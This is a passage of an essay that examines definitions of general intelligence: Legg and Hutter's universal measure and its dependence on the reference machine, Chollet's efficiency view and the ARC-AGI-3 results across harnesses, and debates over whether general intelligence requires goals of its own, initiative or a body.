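| Press left | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Alternate | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total (Υ) | | | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The chess program plays perfectly, but chess has so little weight that the learner scores more than three times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise ranked Deep Blue below a very basic learning program.

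### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't require an agent to have a body. The signals between agent and environment could pass through a robot's cameras and motors or along a line of text, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to cover "disembodied systems such as chat-bots". The machine that only answers questions therefore counts as an agent whose only actions are answers. Waiting to be asked doesn't lower its score, because the environment always sends the first signal and the two then take turns. For the same reason, the formula cannot represent an agent that starts something unprompted.

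To earn rewards in the alternating game, the question-answerer would have to take account of its own last move. It might do very well if it could see the whole exchange so far, but it would fail if it treated every question as new. For this reason, Legg and Hutter criticised tests that only ask for the next item in a sequence. They wrote that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

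The agent's goal is set from outside, because its rewards come from the environment. Legg and Hutter admitted that this does not quite match how people work. Touching something hot is bad for a person because the person's own nervous system makes it painful, so perhaps the reward should come from the agent. But an agent with complete control over its own rewards could award itself the maximum for doing nothing, which they compared to taking drugs. Measuring intelligence by success at self-chosen goals is difficult for the same reason, because an agent can always succeed by choosing easy ones.

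The formula also leaves out how the agent works. An enormous table of ready-made replies would count as highly intelligent if it earned enough reward. Legg and Hutter accepted this in their reply to the philosopher Ned Block, who had used such a table to argue against the Turing test. They wanted powerful and flexible machines, and did not care whether these used a clever algorithm or an enormous table.

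A harder problem is that Legg and Hutter did not know how well people would score. They thought some learning programs might do comparatively well against the human brain, because much of it is specialised for human senses. A definition of general intelligence has to include ordinary adults, but the formula sets no threshold. Nobody can calculate an exact score for a person or a machine, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Legg and Joel Veness, calls this the measure's major downside. Practical tests have to use a sample of environments and a substitute for K. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed one that generates interactive environments automatically and adjusts to agents of different speeds and levels. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists it among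 the proposed tests for general intelligence.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter measured complexity on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes every program length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. That constant is harmless for many mathematical purposes, but it matters here because each bit of difference halves or doubles a weight.

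Suppose the reference machine in the toy example had chess built in, so that chess took only 1 bit to describe while the two button games took 4 and 5. Chess would then have a weight of 1/2, and the button games 1/16 and 1/32. The chess program would score 0.52 and the learner 0.13, reversing their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has such a short program that it dominates the sum, so even an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.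 AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, gets the top score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure, but can score close to the minimum if its own machine is a bad one. Leike and Hutter concluded that intelligence by this measure, which Hutter had co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

In 2007 Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agreed that their bad machines were unnatural, but they could not say what makes a machine natural. This makes it hard to dismiss the machines as ones nobody would choose. One might accept only machines that can easily imitate some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

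*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) offers a partial remedy. It adds negative rewards (punishments) and recommends a machine on which swapping reward and punishment leaves each environment's complexity unchanged. On such a machine, an agent and its mirror image, which seeks what the agent avoids, must have exactly opposite scores. An agent that does nothing ignores rewards, so it is its own mirror image and must score zero. This rules out the most embarrassing result but still leaves many machines to choose from.

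The same work also suggests that, if there are many kinds of intelligence, a researcher could choose the machine to suit the kind they want to measure. They could measure chess intelligence, for example, by choosing a machine on which chess is easy to program. This is a reasonable use of the formula, but it gives up the hope of a single scale for general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues had to decide which abilities to list and how much each should count. Choosing a machine for Legg and Hutter's formula involves the same decision, which the formula had seemed to avoid.

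Other critics object to the preference for simplicity itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet because of the weights, an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. An agent could therefore fail in all the complex environments and lose very little of its score.

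### Skill and the speed of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by giving a system enough practice or built-in knowledge. If two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten thousand, the first has shown more intelligence by this definition. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, defines AGI in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the capacity to learn every skill that people can learn, and to learn it "as efficiently as a human can".

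Legg and Hutter's formula also gives higher scores to fast learners, since an agent misses rewards while it is still learning. But the giant table of replies, which satisfies their formula, would fail Chollet's definition because it never learns anything. Legg and Hutter also disagreed with definitions that take computing resources into account. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

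Chollet's definition does not mention agency, and his first two tests did not require it. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), the candidate sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A machine that only answers questions could take either test. Whether the definition requires a body is less clear. People can learn physical skills, such as swimming, that require a body, but none of the tests includes them.

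By 2025 the grid puzzles were becoming less useful as a test. Each puzzle was supposed to be new to the candidate, but developers could generate millions of similar ones for training. The foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle as a grid of numbers, without mentioning ARC or saying which colour each number stood for. The model still matched the numbers to the right colours in its reasoning. The foundation took this as strong evidence that its training had included ARC puzzles.

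### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games use only basic ideas that the designers expect every person to have, for example that objects persist, things fall or bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green meaning "go". The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and the private ones are harder and deliberately different.

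The score measures how many moves a player needs. On each level, the foundation divides a typical successful human's number of moves by the AI's and squares the result. An AI that takes twice as many moves gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Thinking between moves does not lower the score. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the last counts for a third of the score.

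The foundation's claim that people can solve all the games doesn't mean that any one person can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI estimated from the records of human play that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

"Goal-setting" is one of the four abilities that the foundation wants to test, and *ARC-AGI-3* links it to autonomy and to an agent's "intrinsic drive". The games require the more modest ability to infer a goal that the designers have already chosen. The standard prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but the model has to find out what winning consists of. Inferring this is a cognitive ability, much like working out what a colleague wants from a vague request. A player who ignored the designers' goal and chose another, such as arranging the coloured cells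 in a pleasing pattern, would score nothing.

### From under 1 per cent to 100

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among the leading models, 0.5 per cent. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September on the standard harness and 99.9 per cent on a harness adapted for OpenAI's models. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed several models close to the maximum, but it gives only one score per model and does not name the harness. The standard-harness scores given below for the two newest models were reported by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

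| Model | Listed by ARC Prize | Listed score | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 7.78% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September 2026 | 99.95% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 97.72% | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 100.00% | 70.3% |

Astra's result was a rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent on the same standard harness, which is enormous for two months. People often quoted it as a jump from 7.8 to 99.9 per cent, but that comparison mixes two harnesses, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

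On the adapted harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once the best models understood a game, they needed about as many moves as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it could finish the games.

Astra was much less efficient when measured by cost than by number of moves. Its best run on the 55 semi-private games cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for finishing it. Whether Astra learns "as efficiently as a human can" therefore depends on whether one counts moves or money. Chollet stressed efficiency to separate learning from accumulated practice, and counting moves in an unfamiliar game serves that purpose better than counting computing costs.

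### What the gap between harnesses measures

The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the model's own notes from one move to the next. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and condenses the record when it grows too long. Both scores come from the same model and games, so the difference between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent is due to what the model can remember.

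OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness then in use discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record became too long, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

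The foundation had good reasons to distrust harnesses, because it had seen people put their own knowledge of the games into them. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The first score reflected the researchers' intelligence as well as the model's. The harness adapted for Astra is different, because retaining reasoning and condensing a record give no hints about any game.

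ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to win on the standard harness, where the model has to decide what is worth writing down. That is a real cognitive skill, but the human testers didn't have to rely on it. They remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and anyone who lost that memory after every move would probably play much worse, even with a notebook. The adapted harness is therefore fairer for comparing Astra with people. The standard harness is better for comparing models with one another under identical conditions, although those conditions may suit one company's models more than another's.

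The amount of reasoning Astra could do before each move also affected its scores far more on the standard harness than on the adapted one. Across six settings, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent on the standard harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent on the adapted harness. This suggests that much of the extra reasoning on the standard harness went into recovering what the model had already worked out.

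Legg and Hutter defined an agent as a rule for acting on the whole history so far. A harness that discards part of the history changes the rule, so under their definition the two harnesses create two different agents. The question of which score belongs to "Astra" therefore has no answer until the harness is specified. In the table, the choice of harness can change which model scores higher. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness, but Astra has the higher listed score.

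Even a perfect score would meet only part of Chollet's definition, which refers to any skill that a human can acquire. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life, and does not regard Astra as AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian technology magazine Information Age that the test measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation but leaves out many other aspects of general intelligence. The games are also open to the problem that spoiled the grid puzzles. If a developer trained a model on thousands of similar games, a high score would be evidence of skill at such games, but much weaker evidence of how fast the model learns something new.

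### Whether a system must have a goal

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, went further in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called having a goal the essence of intelligence, citing McCarthy's definition, and said that a system without one merely behaves. Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, predicting the next word. Sutton replied that this doesn't count because predicting text doesn't change the world. He also argued that without a goal, a system has no standard for right and wrong actions, so it cannot learn from experience what to do.

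Sutton's reply to Patel fits the first stage of a language model's training, in which the next word of a document is the same whatever the model guesses. It fits later stages less well, because developers also use reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics and programming problems, where a checker can verify the result. When a model plays one of the ARC games, each move changes what it sees next. The model then has a goal for as long as the game lasts, though somebody else supplied it. Sutton can hardly object to that, because the designer normally supplies the reward in reinforcement learning too.

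The best reply to Sutton's main claim comes from the definition he cites. McCarthy defined intelligence as part of an ability, and people keep their abilities when they are not using them. A sleeping surgeon, for example, still has the ability to operate. Similarly, a language model that pursues nothing between tasks may be able to pursue whatever goal the next user gives it. McCarthy's definition would exclude a system that could never take up a goal, but not one that has none at the moment. Sutton could answer that the sleeping surgeon still has ambitions of her own and the idle model has none, but McCarthy's definition doesn't require a system's goals to be its own.

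Legg and Hutter were more cautious than Sutton. They allowed that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without any objective, but pointed out that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. This is a good reason to give a system goals when testing it, but it doesn't show that having a goal is part of being intelligent.

These replies don't refute Sutton's causal claim about learning. A player who didn't care about winning would have no reason to prefer one move to another, and might never discover the rules of an ARC game. But Astra's results suggest that the goal can be temporary and very general. A one-sentence instruction to win was enough for it to learn games it had never seen, without anyone telling it what winning meant.

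## The view that general intelligence needs self-directed action

People who think general intelligence needs self-directed action count noticing a problem, judging it worth solving and putting it into words as part of thinking. Suppose a hospital has a machine that can answer any medical question. One night a patient who usually chats with the staff goes quiet. A nurse notices, decides that it might matter, takes his temperature and keeps checking until she finds an infection. The machine could have identified the infection from a description of the symptoms, but only after somebody had noticed them and decided to ask. In this view, a system that only carries out other people's goals relies partly on their intelligence.

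The view is more or less demanding depending on which of three grades of action its holder has in mind. In triggered action, a system carries out a task when someone or something prompts it, as a language model does when it answers a question. Initiative means starting work without a prompt, persisting despite obstacles and setting subgoals. A system has goals of its own when it pursues ends that no user, employer or designer supplied. The nurse showed initiative, but the goal of keeping patients well came with her job. A machine might do the same if the hospital connected it to the ward's monitors and gave it a standing instruction to look after everyone. Self-directed action in the full sense requires both initiative and at least some goals of one's own.

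### Drive and persistence

David Wechsler, who devised a widely used intelligence scale for adults, defined intelligence in *The Measurement of Adult Intelligence* (1944) as a person's overall capacity "to act purposefully, to think rationally and to deal effectively with his environment". He accepted Spearman's g and described it as the mind's capacity for intellectual work. But he thought a test of g alone would be a poor test of general intelligence, which he saw as the ability to use that capacity in situations that have a purpose. He argued that a better memory, beyond a necessary minimum, may add little to how well someone copes with life.

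Part of Wechsler's evidence came from decisions about committing people to institutions. One child with an IQ of 75 might clearly need institutional care, while another with the same score, or even a score 5 or 10 points lower, might not. He concluded that working persistently at a task and keeping out of trouble belong in the definition of general intelligence as much as defining words does.

Wechsler also relied on a 1935 statistical study by W. P. Alexander. Alexander identified g and narrower factors for verbal and practical ability, but these left a considerable part of the correlations between his tests unexplained. He attributed the rest to further factors, X and Z, which covered people's interest in the tasks, their persistence and their desire to succeed. Wechsler admitted that these might sound more like temperament or personality. He included them anyway because, in his experience,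 the more successfully psychologists excluded them, the worse their tests measured general intelligence.

Wechsler therefore required initiative, or at least the persistence that forms part of it. He did not require people to choose their own goals, and the examiner set every task in his tests. In *Une étude critique de la théorie de D. Wechsler*, a University of Ottawa master's thesis that reprints Wechsler's chapter, Joly accused him of contradicting himself. Wechsler first wrote that every intellectual ability depends partly on a non-intellectual factor, but later implied that reasoning and learning are free of such factors. This inconsistency weakens his case because it leaves unclear whether drive is already part of each ability or something he wants to add.

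Robert Sternberg's 1985 definition goes further, although Lancaster University's *Intelligence* quotes it beside Wechsler's and presents the two as similar. It describes intelligence as mental activity directed toward "purposive adaptation to, selection and shaping of, real-world environments" that bear on a person's life. Someone with a bad job can adapt to it by learning to handle a difficult manager, shape it by negotiating different duties, or select a new environment by leaving. The intelligent choice depends on what the person wants. Sternberg later wrote of "successful intelligence", the ability to achieve what one wants from life within one's own culture. This comes close to requiring goals of one's own. The Oracle of Delphi, which Chen and colleagues offered as an example of intelligence without autonomy, would have very little intelligence of this kind.

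Researchers who measure abilities usually reply that drive and persistence are personality traits, which affect what people achieve, as good eyesight does, without being part of intelligence. *Intelligence and Personality* (2001), a collection of research reviews, has a separate part on intelligence and conation, the psychologists' word for striving, with chapters on goals, plans and interest. Separating drive from intelligence lets psychologists study how much each contributes to success at school or work. It also offers another explanation for Wechsler's two children, who may have differed in temperament or in how much their families helped them.

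Alexander's X and Z may have a similar explanation. Test designers try to get everyone's best effort, for instance by putting easy questions first to keep up morale. According to *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (2012), this does not always work, especially in research studies where nothing depends on the score. If some of Alexander's subjects were bored, all their results would have been lower, and the statistics would have shown a shared factor. A factor produced this way would reflect a fault in measuring ability and would not justify redefining it.

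But persistence can also depend on cognitive ability. A person may abandon a task because she doesn't care about it, or because she keeps losing track of what she was doing. Losing track is a failure of executive functions, which Burnell and colleagues count as cognitive abilities. The capacity for initiative can therefore be part of intelligence even if the inclination to use it is not.

### An agenda of its own

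In the 1990s, AI researchers began to call many kinds of program "agents". A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it, so a program that only reacts to input could qualify. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would exclude ordinary programs. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and in doing so affects what it will sense later. A payroll program fails this test because the payslips it prints don't normally change the hours it reads in next month.

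A thermostat is harder to exclude. It switches on the heating, which changes the temperature it will sense next. Whether it has its own agenda depends on what "own" means. If an agent only has to keep pursuing a goal without further instructions, the thermostat qualifies, and the definition requires only a simple kind of initiative. The thermostat would not qualify if the goal had to originate in the agent, because the householder chose the temperature.

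In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, objected that most definitions of agency depend on undefined words such as "goal" and "action". They proposed three conditions:

- Individuality: the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them, whereas a cell builds its own membrane.
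- Asymmetry: the system must, at least sometimes, control how it interacts with its environment. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move through the air in much the same way, but the diver brought the fall about.
- Normativity: the system must succeed or fail by a standard of its own. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity, but a cell can fail to find food.

They express the asymmetry in three equations:

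dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent and E the state of its environment. In the first two equations, the agent and environment are alike: how each changes depends on both S and E, under a set of conditions Q. In the third equation, the agent's state changes one of those conditions, p, during some period T. For example, the diver's leg muscles replace the condition of standing on rock with free fall. The environment does not usually adjust the conditions this way.

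Barandiaran and colleagues applied their conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual | Controls the interaction | Own norm | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person having Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
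| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This account requires an agent to have its own goals, but only in a very minimal sense. The bacterium's standard is its own survival, which depends on what it does. Most robots do not qualify, because their designers decide what counts as one robot and what counts as doing well. But Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, and they allow for psychological or cultural norms. A machine could qualify if its activity helped maintain its own organisation. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces the same idea from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

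A system can have a higher one of the three grades of agency without having those below it. The bacterium has goals of its own but cannot plan, while a software agent may set dozens of subgoals for its user and have no goals of its own. Since a bacterium is clearly not a general intelligence, having goals of one's own is not sufficient for general intelligence, and a further argument is needed to show that it is necessary.

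### The argument from new uses

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, offer one. It concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with a goal. A step, for instance, affords climbing. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A generally intelligent system must be able to find new uses for things, like a person who stops a leak in the ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape.
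2. Nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. A computer program can only work out the consequences of categories and properties that its designers built in, openly or implicitly.
4. To recognise a new use, a system must have goals that matter to it, and only a system that maintains itself, as organisms do, has such goals.
5. Therefore no computer program can be generally intelligent, even if it controls a robot.

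Roli and colleagues also adopt a list of the marks of general intelligence that includes "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". Accepting that list makes having one's own goals part of the definition of general intelligence. The argument from new uses goes further, because it is meant to show that a system without such goals will also be worse at solving problems.

Most people would agree that general intelligence includes finding new uses for things, but a use can be new to the finder or new to the world. GPT-6 Astra learned what the keys did in games it had never seen, so those uses were new to the model. Roli and colleagues would presumably not count this, because the games' creators had designed those uses. By that standard, much everyday human problem-solving would not count either.

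Roli and colleagues' main example of an object whose uses nobody can list is an engine block, which can serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. They are right that its use as a paperweight does not imply its use as a nutcracker, but both uses follow from the block's weight, hardness and shape, so nobody has to reason from one to the other. They concede that a program could work out that the block can crack coconuts if it knew that the block had hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things on such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. A system with a large stock of such facts could find many uses that nobody had listed for it.

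The claim about built-in categories is stronger against the planning programs of earlier decades than against systems that learn. Roli and colleagues compare a program's world to a box of Lego bricks, which fit together in a vast number of ways that the manufacturer has fixed, whereas a person can also use sticky tape and a knife. They argue that a neural network is still confined, because its designers choose the data and the measure of success. But evolution also fixed which wavelengths people can see and what causes them pain. To show that the confinement matters, Roli and colleagues would have to name a use for an object that people can find and a trained program cannot. They admit that one can always extend a formal model to cover a new behaviour, and claim only that the process would never end. This leaves open whether there is any particular problem that no program can solve.

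They also cite Avida, a simulation in which small programs compete and evolve. Some of these programs have become parasites or predators, but only by exploiting food sources that the simulation already allowed, and such simulations tend to stop growing more complex. This is evidence about artificial evolution up to 2022, but much weaker evidence about programs that learn from records of the real world. In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton call the idea that programs yield only what people put into them "increasingly out of date", because models now show some ability to generalise to new applications.

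The premise about goals that matter connects the argument to self-direction. In a living cell, enzymes and membranes continually rebuild one another, so some events are good for the cell and others bad. A program has nothing comparable at stake. Roli and colleagues add that a program's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, with nothing coming from "the historicity of internal organization". A commenter in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replied that a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are such a history. This refutes the claim about inputs, since two models with different weights will answer the same question differently. But a model doesn't have to do anything to keep its stored weights in existence, so the point about self-maintenance still stands.

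Even if nothing matters to a program, it doesn't follow that the program cannot find new uses for objects. In Roli and colleagues' example of a robot with an engine block and a coconut, the robot already has the goal of opening the coconut. It has to work out that hardness is relevant and that moving the block to the left is not. A cook who dislikes coconut can solve the same problem for a guest, because the guest's wish is enough to make hardness relevant. Roli and colleagues could answer that the cook learned what is relevant by looking after herself for decades. That causal claim may be true of people but not of machines that learn in other ways.

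Roli and colleagues acknowledge a "quite serious" objection, that observation may not be enough to distinguish true agency from a sophisticated imitation. They reply that their account explains more, including how organisms repair themselves. But a program that imitated agency perfectly would also find new uses for things, which they say no program can do. If such an imitation is possible, a system without goals of its own might solve the same problems as a true agent, even though it would be a different kind of system.

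Jaeger has continued to defend the distinction. His *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) compares living and algorithmic systems and argues that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become so. The podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (Brain Inspired, 2026) locates the difference in the ability to judge which problems are relevant. This version is more promising because it concerns what the nurse did on the ward and doesn't depend on the point about coconuts. Even so, choosing problems well takes initiative and a standard, and the standard can come from someone else, as the nurse's could come from the hospital.

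### Agency by degrees

Recent accounts of AI agency mostly avoid drawing a single line between agents and non-agents. Chai and Railton describe agency through seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from feedback, and doing all this more or less independently. Each comes in degrees, so every agent has a profile across the seven, not just an overall rank. A sponge larva, which can swim towards light and find a place to settle but cannot plan, has low levels of these capacities overall. So does a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when the floor gets dusty.

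In one of their examples, a user asks an AI agent to buy a cinema ticket for a certain evening. Without further prompting, it checks the listings, reads reviews, considers the user's tastes and pays. The agent takes initiative within a task that the user started. Chai and Railton note that people still set the final goals of most AI systems, which are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. They add that agency does not require this limit, since humans and other animals revise their final goals too. They also say that fixed responses make an agent less able to adapt when circumstances change.

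Their main claim about intelligence is that acting helps produce it, because every action tests the agent's expectations and can show that its picture of the world is wrong. They cite AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and became stronger as its developers removed human games and advice. The example supports the claim that agents learn by acting, but not the claim that they need their own goals. AlphaZero's designers gave it the goal of winning, and it never revised that goal.

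The philosopher Leonard Dung also uses an "agency profile". Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, summarise the dimensions of his 2025 account as goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Some philosophers understand intentionality as the ability to act for reasons. Autonomy here means initiative, or working without outside intervention, so an agent could score highly on it while pursuing only its user's goals. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, sort the tests for agents under five headings: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. They count forming objectives, as well as achieving them, as goal-directed behaviour.

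These profiles describe agency without setting a minimum level for general intelligence, but they make the disagreement easier to state. Someone who says that AI agents lack agency may mean that they plan badly, need too much supervision or pursue goals that are not their own. Better engineering might fix the first two problems without changing whose goals the agents pursue.

### The "highly autonomous" clause

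The words "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's charter are better read as a practical requirement than as a claim that self-direction is part of general intelligence. The charter measures AGI by the economically valuable work it can do, and a system that needs a person to approve every step saves little labour. Chai and Railton make the same point about driverless taxis, which would be of little use if passengers had to specify every turn. But a taxi that needed such instructions might have just as much information about the city as one that didn't.

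The clause requires a system to act on its own initiative, but not to have its own goals. Most paid work serves the goals of employers and customers, and Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition, which they also cite, describes models that direct their own processes and use of tools, so it too covers control over the means. Having its own goals could even make a system less useful to an employer. An automated accountant that preferred studying prime numbers to preparing tax returns would be more self-directed than the charter requires, but would do less of the work by which the charter measures AGI.

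## The view that general intelligence needs a body

Those who think general intelligence needs a body believe that people learn to reason by moving around and handling things, and that their bodies go on shaping how they think. They therefore think accounting and plumbing have more in common than they seem to, even though an automated accountant can do its whole job through a keyboard and a plumber can't.

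The view has a strong form, in which a body is part of what general intelligence is, and a weak form, in which a body is only needed to produce it. The brain-in-a-vat thought experiment counts against the strong form but not the weak one.

### Skills that nobody can write down

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the assumption that intelligent behaviour consists of following rules that a programmer could write down. He and his brother Stuart later described how people learn to drive. A beginner follows explicit rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With practice, the driver also listens to the engine. An expert changes gear at the right moment and often can't say what prompted it. The brothers concluded that experts stop using rules, rather than applying them faster, and respond directly to the situation. Hubert Dreyfus called this skilled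 coping.

Dreyfus argued that experts can't be relying only on unconscious rules too complicated to state, because such rules would lead to a regress. A driver who follows the rule "keep a safe distance" still has to judge what distance is safe in fog or behind a wobbling cyclist. A programmer can add rules for fog and cyclists, but those have exceptions too, and the driver then needs more rules to decide which rule applies. At some point a person has to see what matters without a rule. Dreyfus thought people can do this because they have bodies and needs. People see a chair as something to sit on, for example, because they get tired and their knees bend.

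The regress is a serious problem for a system made of written rules, as many AI systems were when Dreyfus began writing. It is less of a problem for neural networks, which learn from examples without anyone telling them what to look for. In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus acknowledged this difference but argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it had similar needs and a similar body. This is a version of the weak form, and it concerns only human-like generalisation, so a system might still generalise well in a different way.

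Ma and Narayanan also attribute to Dreyfus the argument that the physical world contains more detail than symbols can convey. They reply that a digital system can reproduce a continuous signal exactly by sampling it at twice its highest frequency, and that human senses have limited resolution anyway. This answers the objection about detail but not the regress, because a driver with a perfect recording of a street would still have to work out which part of it matters.

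### Robots without a map

The Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a robot that relied on written descriptions of its world, between 1966 and 1972. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, Shakey's computer turned camera images into a symbolic model of the room, combined the model with stored descriptions, and planned what to do. Some tasks took days, even in a room the researchers had carefully arranged.

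In *Intelligence Without Representation*, the roboticist Brooks (1991) described robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices and had no central model of the world. He built them from separate activities that ran at the same time, each with its own link between sensing and acting. His robot Allen had three. Wander sent it in a random direction, Explore steered it toward a target, and Avoid made it stop and turn when something, such as a chair, was in the way. Explore could override Wander to keep the robot on course. Allen didn't need to remember where the chair was, because its sensors would detect it again whenever that mattered. Brooks called this using the world "as its own model".

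This design depends on a body because each movement changes what the sensors detect, which produces the next movement. Robotic vacuum cleaners later used the same ideas, but they are not generally intelligent, and critics doubted that adding more layers of the same kind would make them so. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that a creature without concepts is limited in what it can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Mohan Matthen. An animal that knows the way from A to B and from A to C, and works out how to get from B to C, seems to need some internal record of how the three places relate. People also think about unicorns, and about what would happen if they sawed through a tree, and the world can't serve as its own model of things that don't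 exist or haven't happened.

*Intelligence without Robots*, another reply to Brooks, agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but argued that the agents did not have to be robots. It proposed software environments such as operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper and easier to repeat. Like a robot, a program that manages files has to deal with an environment that changes without warning. If Brooks's robots succeeded because of constant feedback, such a program could get that feedback too.

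### A body that does some of the work

*How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (2006), by Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard, collects cases in which a body's shape and materials do work that a computer would otherwise have to do. Pfeifer and Bongard called this morphological computation. For example, a robot hand with soft fingers can close around a cup without calculating the cup's exact shape.

One of their examples is the passive walker, a type of machine that the engineer Tad McGeer developed around 1990. It has legs but no motor, sensors or computer, and it walks down a gentle slope. While one leg supports the machine, the other swings forward like a pendulum, hits the ground and becomes the new support. Gravity adds energy on the way down, and each footfall takes some away.

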